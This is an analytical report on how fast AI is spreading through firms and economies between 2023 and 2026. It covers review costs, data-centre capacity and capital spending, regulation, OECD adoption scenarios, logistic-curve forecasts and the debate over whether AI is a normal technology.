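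Within firms, AI use spread well beyond technical staff. Six months after adoption, engineers and other technical workers made up about 11% of weekly users at the average firm, while managers and directors made up about 24%. These are shares of users, so they do not show which groups were most likely to adopt AI. Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm.

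### Skills, data and reorganised work

In the British government survey, 67% of firms that had adopted AI and 78% of those planning to adopt it cited limited skills, expertise or understanding of how to use it as a barrier. ONS found this problem to be much rarer. Even among businesses with 100 to 249 employees, where it was most common, only about 18% said a lack of expertise had prevented or delayed adoption in the previous three months, and 41% of firms with ten or more employees reported no barriers. Both findings can be true if missing skills limit what firms do with AI more often than they stop firms from starting.

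Skills may also explain why gains in experiments don't appear in company accounts. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, aleximas writes that researchers in controlled studies often train participants and tell them to use the tool. Most workplaces do less of both. A firm without that support might gain less from the same software, much as Norwegian firms with few graduates gained little from broadband.

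Training is not enough if the AI system lacks the information the work requires. An employee drafting a contract knows what the client refused last time and which terms the finance director will accept. That knowledge may be in old emails, incompatible databases or colleagues' heads. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, studied businesses that connect their own software to Anthropic's Claude models. They concluded that complex uses of AI would depend heavily on supplying the right context, and that some firms might first have to modernise their data at considerable cost. The price of using the models seemed to matter less, since the most common tasks tended to be more expensive than rarer ones.

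Firms may also have to change how they divide work. Esposito and Zhang recall that factories redesigned their layouts and processes as electric motors replaced older machinery. Kristina McElheran, who led the 2018 study of AI adoption, says in an MIT Sloan article that when a firm improves one part of a system, the other parts have to keep up. A sales team that uses AI to write five times as many proposals needs lawyers to approve them and staff to deliver what it sells. McElheran thinks inertia and the cost of adjustment may be the biggest barriers to AI, as they were for the internet.

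Most firms have not yet attempted changes on that scale. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of US adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and that 66% used it only to assist with tasks, not to take them over. Business use of the internet was similar in 2000, when most large business sites had e-mail but few had rebuilt their processes around the internet. Firms that used AI more broadly also performed better commercially, but successful firms can afford more experiments, so the correlation doesn't show how much they gained from AI.

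### Review and testing

Someone usually has to check AI's work, and that cost can decide whether a firm uses it. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm gives a task to AI when

pk/γ + wv ≤ w

Here w is the cost of having a person do the task. The first term is the cost of computing, where p is the price of computing, k is the amount the task needs, including failed attempts, and γ is the AI system's efficiency. The second term is the cost of review and correction, which take a fraction v of the original working time.

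Suppose a task takes an hour and labour costs $40 an hour. If computing costs $2 and review takes half an hour, the AI method costs $22, a saving of 45%. Free computing would increase the saving only to 50%, because review would still cost $20. If review takes 57 minutes, the AI method costs $40 and the firm saves nothing. Cheaper computing therefore helps little once review is the main expense. More reliable AI would help more, because it would reduce review time.

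Review can also limit output when AI speeds up only one part of a process. Suppose coding takes up 40% of the time a software release takes, and design, review, testing and approval take up the rest. If AI makes coding three times as fast and changes nothing else, the firm can produce about 36% more releases. Even instant coding would allow only about 67% more, because the other steps would take as long as before. If AI makes coding three times as fast and halves the time the other steps take, releases could rise by about 130%.

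Counting only the code written would therefore overstate the firm's gain. Benaich advises firms to compare completed work with work done the previous way under similar conditions, in terms of quality, time taken, human review needed, error rates and full cost.

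## Computing capacity, power and regulation as limits on AI, 2023 to 2026

Most people can reach a chatbot with the phone and connection they already have, so AI needs little new telecom infrastructure to spread. But AI models run on specialised chips in data centres, and in 2025 and 2026 companies could not build those fast enough to meet demand.

### AI traffic on mobile networks

Ericsson (2026) found that consumer generative AI's share of one mobile operator's traffic rose fivefold in 18 months, but only from 0.06% to 0.31%. Video makes up almost 80% of mobile traffic worldwide.

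The measurement covered 29 AI apps during one week in early autumn 2026, according to IEEE Techblog, and ChatGPT produced about 70% of the AI traffic. The operator serves an advanced market where most people have high-end phones (EconoTimes, *Ericsson Flags Rising GenAI Traffic as 5G Subscriptions Surpass 3.4 Billion*, 2026), so the share may well be lower elsewhere. Ericsson warns against assuming the same growth at other operators. The measurement also excludes AI use over Wi-Fi.

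AI's share of this operator's traffic rose fivefold, but the volume of AI traffic probably rose more because total traffic was also growing. If the total grew by 22% a year, the worldwide rate, AI traffic rose about sevenfold.

AI traffic is still small mainly because text takes up little data. A 500-word answer is about three kilobytes, while a minute of high-definition video is more than 10,000 times that. The average smartphone uses about 25 gigabytes a month, and 0.31% of that is roughly two minutes of video. AI also did not need the newest networks, since 55% of the operator's AI traffic ran over 4G.

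If AI's share of mobile traffic kept rising fivefold every 18 months, it would reach about 40% by the spring of 2031. Investors in the 1990s lost fortunes by extrapolating this way. In Ericsson's own scenarios, AI accounts for either 8% or 20% of the growth in mobile traffic to 2031. Total traffic roughly doubles by then, so AI would make up about a tenth of the total even in the higher scenario.

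AI could also strain mobile networks by increasing uploads, because the networks are designed mostly for downloads. Uploads made up about 30% of the operator's AI traffic, compared with about 10% of mobile traffic generally. In Ericsson's scenarios, uploads grow three- to fivefold between 2025 and 2031. That growth depends on voice, live video and AI devices becoming popular, and Ericsson's 2019 traffic forecast was too high partly because new devices did not catch on. Ericsson's *Continued strong growth of mobile network data traffic in Q2 2026* attributes the growth in data per subscription so far mainly to video.

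### How a data centre differs from a mast

A phone mast serves only the few kilometres around it, so people farther away must wait for an operator to build another, whereas a data centre can serve users on other continents. Once OpenAI had enough computers to run ChatGPT, it could offer the service in most of the world at once, so AI largely skipped the stage in which customers wait for a network to reach their area.

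A video service can send the same stored film to a million people, but a chatbot has to use computing capacity to generate each answer afresh, with billions of calculations for every word. When chips run short, everyone can still open the website, so the company has to ration use by capping it, slowing it down or raising the price. The busy signals that followed AOL's switch to unlimited dial-up came from a similar shortage. This kind of shortage limits how much people can use a service more than whether they can reach it, and a coverage map would not show it.

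### Capital spending

Five large technology companies made more than $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, mostly in data centres, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA, or International Energy Agency, expected a further rise of 75% in 2026. Four companies publish spending plans that Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracked through the year:

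| Plans for 2026, in billions of dollars | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As of January | 200 | 175–185 | Over 140 (estimate) | 115–135 | Over 640 |
| As of July | 220 | 195–205 | 175 | 130–145 | 720–745 |
| As of October | 220 | 195–205 | 170 | 135–145 | 720–740 |

The October total is nearly three times what the four companies spent in 2024 (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). In the third quarter of 2026 they spent over $210 billion, about six times what the world's mobile operators paid for radio network equipment in all of 2025. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings at 2.5% of national output, compared with an average of 1.3% between 2009 and 2024.

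More spending did not always mean more capacity. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon added $20 billion to its spending plan because memory chips had become more expensive. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, which suggests that finance was not yet its limiting factor.

Finance could also become a limit on AI. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In *Are we seeing another dot-com moment?*, Aquije Ballon and Ortiz Chavez found that higher earnings explained most of the rise in US share prices since 2023, whereas in the late 1990s technology shares rose mainly because investors paid more for each dollar of profit. They also found that companies now carry much more debt relative to equity. Their article describes the dot-com boom as largely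 about software and internet platforms, which leaves out the fibre that carriers were laying at the same time.

The long-distance fibre that carriers built is the closer comparison to AI's data centres. Carriers built it even though long-distance capacity was not the limiting factor, while AI companies are short of computing now. Fibre also stays useful for decades if it goes unused, but computing equipment does not last as long. Google spent about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. If demand for AI arrived five years late, much of today's equipment would be near the end of its life.

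### Buildings, parts and electricity

Companies can't open a data centre until the slowest part is ready. The IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that a data centre could be running in two to three years, while a new transmission line in a rich country took four to eight. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) places the main bottlenecks on a timeline of up to six years. They include gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, memory chips and advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Because of these bottlenecks, the agency kept its central outlook for data centre electricity demand to 2030 close to its 2025 version, even though investment had surged.

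More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects worldwide are waiting for a grid connection, according to an IEA estimate cited by Electrek. This total is a poor measure of how many data centres are waiting, because it includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries, and because developers often apply in several places for a project they will build once. The IEA also reports that several jurisdictions have placed moratoriums on new data centres while grid operators work through the backlog. Singapore, for instance, paused approvals from 2019 until 2022.

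Older data centres can't always support the new equipment. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a refrigerator-sized space in an AI data centre will have the peak electricity demand of 65 households in the next few years. A building designed for ordinary servers may have neither the wiring nor the cooling for that. The thousands of data centres that existed before ChatGPT therefore gave AI less of a head start than existing phones and broadband lines did.

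These delays resemble the ones that held back broadband, since both involve local permits, scarce equipment and crews digging trenches. But a late broadband rollout left particular streets without broadband, while the owner of a delayed data centre in Virginia can serve the same customers from Ohio, so the shortage has a small effect on everyone who uses the service.

### Evidence of a shortage

The largest cloud providers have reported a shortage of capacity for two years. Microsoft could not meet demand for its cloud services throughout 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That October, Google expected supply to stay tight through 2026, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025). In July 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company would not have enough capacity to meet all demand that year, and probably not in 2027 either.

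Evidence of a shortage is more persuasive from a buyer of computing than from executives, who have a reason to tell investors that customers are queuing, particularly when asking for patience with record spending. Anthropic rents most of its computing, and until May 2026 it reduced the usage limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, at peak hours for some subscribers. It then agreed to take all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 chips. When it announced the deal, Anthropic also said it was removing the peak-hour reduction and doubling the tool's five-hour limits on most paid plans. This is good evidence that a lack of chips had kept the limits low. However, the data centre already existed, so the deal moved capacity to Anthropic without adding to the world's supply.

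Anthropic also paid extra to get computing quickly. In its share prospectus, it calls the market for computing "intensely competitive" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and warns that its main suppliers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) could put their own AI products first. In the third quarter of 2026, it bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing, equal to almost 30% of its operating expenses (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, Amended*). The company said this "currently costs significantly more" than computing under its multi-year contracts.

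Anthropic blamed its operating loss of $567 million that quarter mainly on short-term computing. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, also lists $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made a profit. The adjusted operating margin, which excludes them and stock-based pay, is a better measure of what scarce computing cost the company. It fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of expensive short-term computing.

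Easing the limits on computing capacity depends on projects that other companies have yet to finish. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that can end early. Only $4.3 billion of that spending is due by September 2027. From early 2027, either side can also end the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice.

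These constraints did not keep many newcomers away, since the share of American workers using generative AI was growing faster than before. The shortage of computing capacity probably mostly affected people and firms that already used AI heavily, such as programmers who kept reaching their usage limits. Counts of users would therefore miss most of its effect.

### Cheaper computing and heavier tasks

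Computing could stop being scarce if AI became efficient enough. Electricity use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to an IEA finding reported by Enlit World. Yet the electricity demand of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

If each task took a tenth of the electricity and total consumption rose by half, AI systems would have done 15 times as many tasks of the same kind. The real number is probably smaller, because data centres also train new models and people have moved on to tasks that use more electricity.

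The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it takes. Suppose a question to a chatbot uses 5,000 tokens at $10 per million, so it costs 5 cents. A year later the price has fallen to $2 per million, but the customer now asks an AI agent to find and fix a fault in a program. The agent reads files, tries several repairs and tests each one, using a million tokens. The bill is $2, which is 40 times as much, although each token costs 80% less. The customer may still be delighted, since the agent has done work that would have taken a programmer an hour.

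Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says that some organisations have pulled back from Claude Code because of its cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) warned in June that Anthropic's reliance on business customers could become a weakness if they rebelled against AI costs. Its sales show no sign of a general revolt. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, even though price cuts and discounts reduced it by about $600 million. At the old prices and the same level of use, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%.

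Those figures also show that little of the fall in costs reaches the average bill. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by only about 3%, far less than a tenfold annual improvement in efficiency might suggest. Many customers seem to spend the savings on more capable models and longer tasks. Meta expects to make its Muse AI more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, but whether that frees up chips depends on how much more people then use it.

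Telecom customers were moving towards flat prices at the equivalent stage. AOL dropped hourly charges in 1996, and Korean broadband spread partly because heavy users paid nothing extra. AI pricing may move in the opposite direction. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says that customers are using more tokens per task and expects usage-based charges to replace Anthropic's subscriptions. If that happens, people could adopt AI as fast as before but ration it more carefully, as dial-up users did when they paid by the hour.

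### Rules for networks and rules for uses

Before they could start, mobile operators needed spectrum licences and often mast permits, and some broadband entrants needed rules that opened the incumbent's lines to them. When a government acted late, every customer waited, as Indians did for 5G.

OpenAI needed no comparable licence to release ChatGPT. Legal limits on AI came later and piecemeal. A hospital has to consider medical device rules and patient confidentiality, a bank has to justify its lending decisions, and a law firm is responsible for what it files in court. AI can therefore be common in one department of an organisation and absent from another.

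At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, a way to object to the use of personal data and an age check. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the coding output of Italian GitHub users fell by about half in the first two working days after the block, compared with users elsewhere in Europe, and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose, and users evidently found a ban on one website easier to get around than the lack of a phone mast in their area.

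In 2025, Italy still had one of the lowest rates of generative AI use in the EU, at about 20% of people aged 16 to 74. The ban is an unlikely cause, since Romania never had one and its rate was even lower.

Data protection rules delayed the EU launch of one of the biggest consumer AI products. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 but did not bring it to the EU until March 2025, after Ireland's regulator had objected to its plan to train models on users' public posts. Europeans could use ChatGPT in the meantime, so Meta probably lost more users from the delay than AI as a whole did, although some people only try AI when it appears in an app they already have.

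The EU's AI Act is a poor explanation for Europe's lower AI use up to 2025. Its requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were not due to apply until August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. Firms may have held back in anticipation, but that can't explain why Estonians used generative AI so much more than Romanians under the same law.

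Medicine offers better evidence of a lasting delay. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist reading the image. Its maker had first tested it on 900 patients. American doctors had no dedicated billing code for such a test until 2021. Wu and colleagues analysed US insurance claims up to June 2023 and found that only two uses of medical AI had passed 10,000 claims. Testing for diabetic eye damage was one of the two, but the country had some 38 million diabetics. FDA authorisation was not enough to bring the test into wide use, and the wait for a billing code may have mattered as much.

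Software that writes up a doctor's notes from a recorded conversation spread much faster. In October 2023 a large group of Kaiser Permanente doctors in California introduced such a tool, and within ten weeks 3,442 of them had used it in about 303,000 patient visits. The FDA has generally not treated this software as a medical device. It also saves the doctor time that evening and runs on a phone, while the eye test needs a special camera. Because the two tools spread at such different rates, a single figure for "AI in healthcare" would be a bad basis for a forecast.

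Professional rules tend to require people to check AI's work rather than ban its use. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a court filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge objected to the lawyers' failure to check the AI's work, not to their use of it. Such a rule increases the effort of review, which already determines whether many tasks are worth giving to AI.

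Some rules also make access to AI depend on location, as access to a telecom network does, when it otherwise would not. Anthropic says that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing in their own region to comply with the law, and it is adding capacity in Asia and Europe partly for them. A bank that has to keep its records in the country can't send them to a data centre on another continent, even if that data centre has spare capacity.

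Most firms do not appear to be waiting for regulators. In an ONS survey, 41% of British businesses with ten or more employees said they faced no barriers to adopting AI, so legal problems can have affected at most 59%, and many of those had other reasons. However, a survey of firms is likely to understate the effect of regulation. If a supplier never seeks approval for a medical product, the clinics that might have bought it have no regulatory barrier to report.

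## Forecasts of how fast AI will spread, 2024 to 2026

AI's record is short, so forecasters who want to know how many firms will use it in ten years usually assume it will spread as fast as an older technology did. Economists at the OECD took the early growth of electricity, of computers and the internet, and of mobile phones as three possible speeds for AI, then estimated how each would affect productivity.

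### The OECD's three scenarios

The OECD's *Miracle or Myth* (2024) focused on the United States. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the G7 countries, and *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 76 economies.

The economists start from the share of firms that regularly use AI in core business functions, such as making goods or providing services. A firm whose staff occasionally draft an e-mail with a chatbot doesn't count. By this definition, about 6% of US firms used AI in 2024. National surveys differ, so they adjust each country's figure and average it with a prediction based on things like income, internet use, education and research spending. The UK and Japan had no suitable survey, so their starting levels come from predictions alone.

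The next step is to add an older technology's growth over its first ten years. The gains in the table come from *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of slides by the OECD's economics department.

| Scenario | Borrowed from | Gain over ten years | US firms using AI in 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Electricity | 23 points | About 30% |
| Medium | Computers and the internet | 40 points | About 45% |
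| Fast | Mobile phones | 60 points | About 60% |

The 2026 version replaces simple addition with a logistic curve that has a ceiling of 80%. In the fast scenario, the US share rises by 57 points, to about 63%, while Chile's share starts at about 1% and rises by 28 points. The model assumes that countries differ only in timing. Both results imply a growth rate, r, of about 0.38, so Chile follows the US curve about five years later.

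To get from adoption to productivity, the economists multiply three numbers for each industry:

productivity gain = gain per task × share of tasks exposed to AI × rise in adoption

The study uses a gain of 30% per task, which is cautious compared with experiments that found gains from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding. A task counts as exposed if AI could make it much faster. Across the countries studied, 20% to 40% of tasks are exposed with the language models of 2023 alone, and just over 30% to 60% with extra software built around them.

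If half of all tasks are exposed to AI, productivity on those tasks rises by 30%, and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, the overall gain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6% over ten years, which is about 0.6 percentage points a year. The gain in output per worker is larger, about 0.9 points a year, because more productive firms also invest in more equipment. That matches the top of the OECD's 2024 range for the United States, 0.4 to 0.9 points. If adoption rises by 57 points instead, the gain in output per worker is about 1.3 points a year, the top of the 2025 range.

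The 2024 charts compared AI with electricity, the PC and the internet, so most of the increase at the top of the range seems to come from adding mobile phones to the list. The formula multiplies by adoption, so the choice of historical comparison matters as much as the evidence on what AI can do. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses a similar framework but bases its timeline on technologies like the commercial web and cloud computing.

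### Problems with the borrowed curves

The AI forecast concerns firms, but the mobile phone curve counts individuals because the OECD economists had no data on firms. It is unclear whether this makes the forecast too fast or too slow. A company would have counted as a mobile phone user as soon as one salesperson carried a phone, so the curve for firms probably rose sooner. But the AI forecast concerns regular use in core functions, and few companies rebuilt those around the mobile phone within ten years.

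The starting date is a bigger problem. The OECD counts from each technology's "user-friendly breakthrough". According to chart notes reproduced in *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024), these breakthroughs were the electric motor for electricity, IBM's PC for the PC and the launch of ChatGPT for AI. The first commercial US cellular network opened in 1983, and ten years later only about 6% of Americans had a subscription. A curve that reaches 60% after ten years has to start around 1994, so the fast scenario leaves out the mobile phone's slow first decade. That may be fair, since early mobile phones were bulky and very expensive and ChatGPT was free, but this judgement raises the forecast a lot.

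The curves for the older technologies also count any use by firms or people, while AI has to reach core functions to count. Forman and colleagues' measure of advanced internet use in large US workplaces is a better match. It stood at about 13% at the end of 2000, five years after the internet opened to commercial traffic. A curve through the OECD's medium figures for 2024 and 2034 rises by about 14 percentage points in its first five years. The medium scenario is therefore close to the pace of advanced internet adoption in large workplaces, though small ones probably adopted it more slowly.

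Early results favour the fast scenario. In October 2025, about 10% of US firms answered yes to the Census Bureau's original question about AI "in producing goods or services", which is the closest to the OECD's definition. The fast curve implies about 9% by then and the medium curve about 8%. A gap of a point or two means little, because the starting level of 6% isn't a pure Census figure, and the comparison ended a month later when the Bureau changed the question. Filippucci and colleagues also note that official measures of AI use rose by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both the EU and the United States, which would lead to about 60% in ten years if it continued. They still treat the medium scenario as central, because they expect deeper use to require heavy investment in data, skills and reorganised work.

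In countries without good surveys, a forecast can depend heavily on the assumed starting level. The OECD's prediction method puts core use in India at 0.04% of firms, but several surveys found more adoption there than in the United States, so Filippucci and colleagues also try a starting level of 9.3%. At the fast growth rate, forecast adoption in 2034 is about 2% of Indian firms with the lower starting level and nearly 70% with the higher one.

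### Extending the official surveys

A forecaster can extend AI's own adoption curve instead of assuming that AI will spread as fast as an earlier technology did. On the Census Bureau's broader question, about AI use in any business function, 17.3% of businesses reported using AI in early November 2025, and an average of 24.6% did across three readings in the autumn of 2026. Those two figures are enough to draw a logistic curve once the forecaster picks a ceiling.

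In a logistic curve, the ratio of adopters to those still to adopt grows at a constant rate, r. If every firm will eventually use AI, the ratio rose from 0.21 to 0.33 in eleven months, as the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. This implies an r of about 0.48 a year. At that rate, the ratio would reach 1, which is 50% adoption, in 2.3 years, around February 2029.

With a ceiling of 60%, the ratio has to rise roughly sevenfold, from 24.6:35.4 now to 50:10. The fitted growth rate is higher, at 0.58, but the curve still takes 3.4 years to reach 50%, in spring 2030. Using any one of the three autumn readings instead of their average moves these dates by up to three months.

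The same calculation with the two British surveys gives earlier dates:

| Survey | Latest figure | Growth rate r, 100% ceiling | Reaches 50%, 100% ceiling | Reaches 50%, 60% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, all sizes | 24.6%, autumn 2026 | 0.48 | Early 2029 | Spring 2030 |
| ONS, ten or more employees | 35%, June 2026 | 0.50 | Autumn 2027 | Mid-2028 |
| UK government survey | 32%, early 2026 | 0.90 | Around the start of 2027 | Mid-2027 |

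The American and ONS surveys imply almost the same speed of adoption, but half of businesses will use AI sooner in Britain because adoption there starts from a higher level. This is partly because the ONS figure leaves out the smallest firms. Among British businesses with up to nine employees, which make up the great majority, 28% used AI in June 2026. If their adoption also follows a curve with an r of 0.50, half of them will use AI by about May 2028, so firm size accounts for roughly half of the 17-month gap between the two countries. The rest may reflect the wording of the questions, since the American one covers only the previous two weeks.

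The government survey also differs from the ONS data on speed, with AI use doubling between its only two rounds, a year apart. The doubling may be real, because the ONS growth rate is an average over almost three years and could obscure a recent acceleration. But the fast curve implies that about 38% of British firms used AI in June 2026, while the ONS figures for small and large firms suggest a total of about 30%. The next government survey should help settle which growth rate is right. If the fast curve is right, a survey in early 2027 will find about 54% of firms using AI, compared with about 44% at the ONS growth rate.

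A ceiling of 60% has some support in what firms say about AI, but their present opinions are a weak basis for an upper limit on what they will do. In early 2026, 38% of British firms told the government that AI was not relevant to them. If none of them ever changed their minds, adoption would stop at 62%. But a year earlier 51% had said the same, which would have put the ceiling at 49%.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such curves. *Technological progress at national level* (Tankwa, Vazquez Bassat and colleagues, 2025), the source of the OECD's adoption speeds, found that the logistic curve worked well across 27 sets of technology data. *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions* (Tankwa, 2026) warns that S-curves are patterns in data, not causes or laws, and that careless use can make a contested process look inevitable. *Universality and predictability of technology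 diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting method that has been tested for accuracy. Solar power has decades of data, compared with two points for each AI curve above, but the method's 90% range for the world's solar power output in 2050 still runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year.

One earlier extrapolation has held up so far. In 2025, when nearly 40% of businesses in Ramp's payment data were paying for AI, Epoch AI fitted an S-curve that reached about 80% by 2028. Ramp recorded 55.9% in September 2026, which again implies an r of about 0.5 and would bring the share to 80% around the end of 2028. The match is only approximate because Epoch AI had reweighted the data to resemble the mix of American industries.

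These dates are consistent with the OECD's, because half of US firms could use AI for something by 2029 while far fewer use it regularly in their core work.

### Whether adoption delays have shortened

People who expect AI to spread quickly often argue that each technology spreads faster than the last. The best long-run evidence comes from the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who measured the delay between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. In a working paper, they found that this adoption lag averaged 47 years across 15 technologies in 166 countries (reported in McCune, *Technology Adoption*, 2008).

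Fink and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Their estimates fall from 51 years for the telephone to 14 for mobile phones and PCs, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G. On average, the lag shortens modestly, by about 1.1% for each year later a technology was invented, and by 0.7% in advanced economies. At those rates, a technology invented 25 years after another has a lag about 24% shorter, or 16% shorter in advanced economies.

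For technologies invented since 1990, the researchers estimate that the lag shrinks much faster, by 5.7% a year, which would cut it by about three-quarters over 25 years. That estimate relies only on 2G, 3G and 4G, and the data for all three count people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. The same data imply that developing countries use 4G 35% more intensively than advanced ones, which is believable for network coverage but not for use.

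The method can't show whether advanced economies have come to use new technologies more intensively. It compares each country with the average of the advanced economies for the same technology, so the advanced economies' own average is always zero.

AI fits the trend towards shorter lags, since ChatGPT was available in most countries within months of its release. But a lag ends when a technology reaches a country, so the trend is little help in predicting how long firms will take to change their work once they have access.

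### The case for slow spread

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will be as important as electricity but expect its full effects to take decades. In his slides for a talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people begin to use them, and finally organisations, laws and habits adapt. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and better models mostly speed up the first.

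The later stages also hold back the earlier ones, because developers often need experience from real use to improve a product. *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman's essay on the argument, contrasts AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero surpassed every human chess player after only hours of playing against itself, while self-driving cars have taken some two decades because developers had to put them on roads, collect data, improve the software and repeat. If most work is more like driving than chess, AI's abilities can't get far ahead of its adoption.

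Safety concerns also slow the spread of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After an experience like that, a hospital has good reason to test the next product for longer.

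In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to most evidence of rapid adoption, arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". Offering a feature to hundreds of millions of people doesn't mean they use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on a given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but it counted uses such as transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

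Their criticism of the best-known chart in the debate has held up less well. The chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. They reply that those users were curious early adopters and that the total only doubled over the following year. But growth then picked up, and ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025. Neither the early burst nor the slowdown after it proved how fast AI would spread.

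It is also hard to say what evidence would count against their view. They argue that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind, since the barriers to adoption lie outside the technology. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think the outcome depends on choices people have yet to make. These positions are consistent, but they leave adoption data as almost the only test. They do say they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

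*AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by a critic, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like past technologies. That is logically right, because slow and fast spread can look alike early on. For the same reason, slow adoption today is not much evidence for the critic's view.

### How AI differs from a network

The simplest argument that AI will spread fast is that it needs no new device or cable. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that it needs neither, but think this made diffusion only slightly faster. In their account, people who adopted dial-up in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea while PC prices fell and they practised at work or at a friend's house. They say AI reaches everyone at once, so each person has to decide immediately whether to use it, which makes adoption feel faster than it is.

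The mobile record suggests that "slightly" is too weak for individuals. In the UK, 4G went from 10% to 50% in half the time 3G took, largely because people already had smartphones. But removing one obstacle speeds up adoption only until people run into another. American broadband spread little faster than dial-up had, even though most of its customers already owned computers.

For firms, the next obstacle is often their own organisation. Operators made 5G available to many factories, but few factories rebuilt their production around it. Similarly, a manufacturer needs much more than access to AI before it can hand purchasing or quality control over to an AI system.

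Telecom customers usually had to replace equipment to benefit from a new generation of technology, but AI companies can improve a service overnight. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models through the marketplace OpenRouter moved to the newest model within two months. That pace is closer to a software update than to a phone replacement. A recent version of iOS, for example, took about five weeks to reach half of eligible iPhones.

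Fitted curves tend to underestimate how many people will eventually adopt a technology. The error may be larger for AI, because a product that keeps improving can attract people who rejected the first version.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that more capable models won't remove the barriers to using them. The acceleration among both new and old ChatGPT Enterprise customers in early 2026 is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. It's weaker evidence about whether firms are reorganising, since they can send more requests to a chatbot without changing how they work. Telecom rollouts support a narrower claim, that an improvement speeds up adoption when it addresses what is holding customers back. Faster 3G networks did little for phone users until phones and apps could use the speed.

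The most distinctive argument for fast spread is that AI can help install itself. An AI system might connect a firm's website to its stock records, convert old files and draft instructions for staff. Firms in 2000 had to pay people to do all of this. *Lab vs. Life* argues that AI adapts to the job, whereas earlier technologies required firms to restructure jobs around them. It adds that new companies, or countries with few rules, might adopt AI aggressively and force cautious rivals to follow.

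If AI can supply some of the skill that many small Norwegian firms lacked when broadband arrived, small firms could catch up faster this time. No telecom technology could supply such skill. The closest parallel is the app store, which spared developers a separate deal with each operator.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that programming seldom holds firms back. They argue that earlier computing already sped up the parts of a job that software handles well, and that what remains slow usually involves regulation or agreement between people. American air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone involved knows the drawbacks of the delay. An AI system could write new software for it but could not approve the software or decide who is liable for a collision.

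Both sides are probably right about different firms. A 20-person wholesaler whose main problem is an old database has more to gain from AI that writes software than a hospital whose main problem is proving that a product is safe. So far, most American adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions, which suggests that it doesn't install itself. But these firms chose their systems in 2025 or earlier, and the argument that AI will install itself is about better ones.

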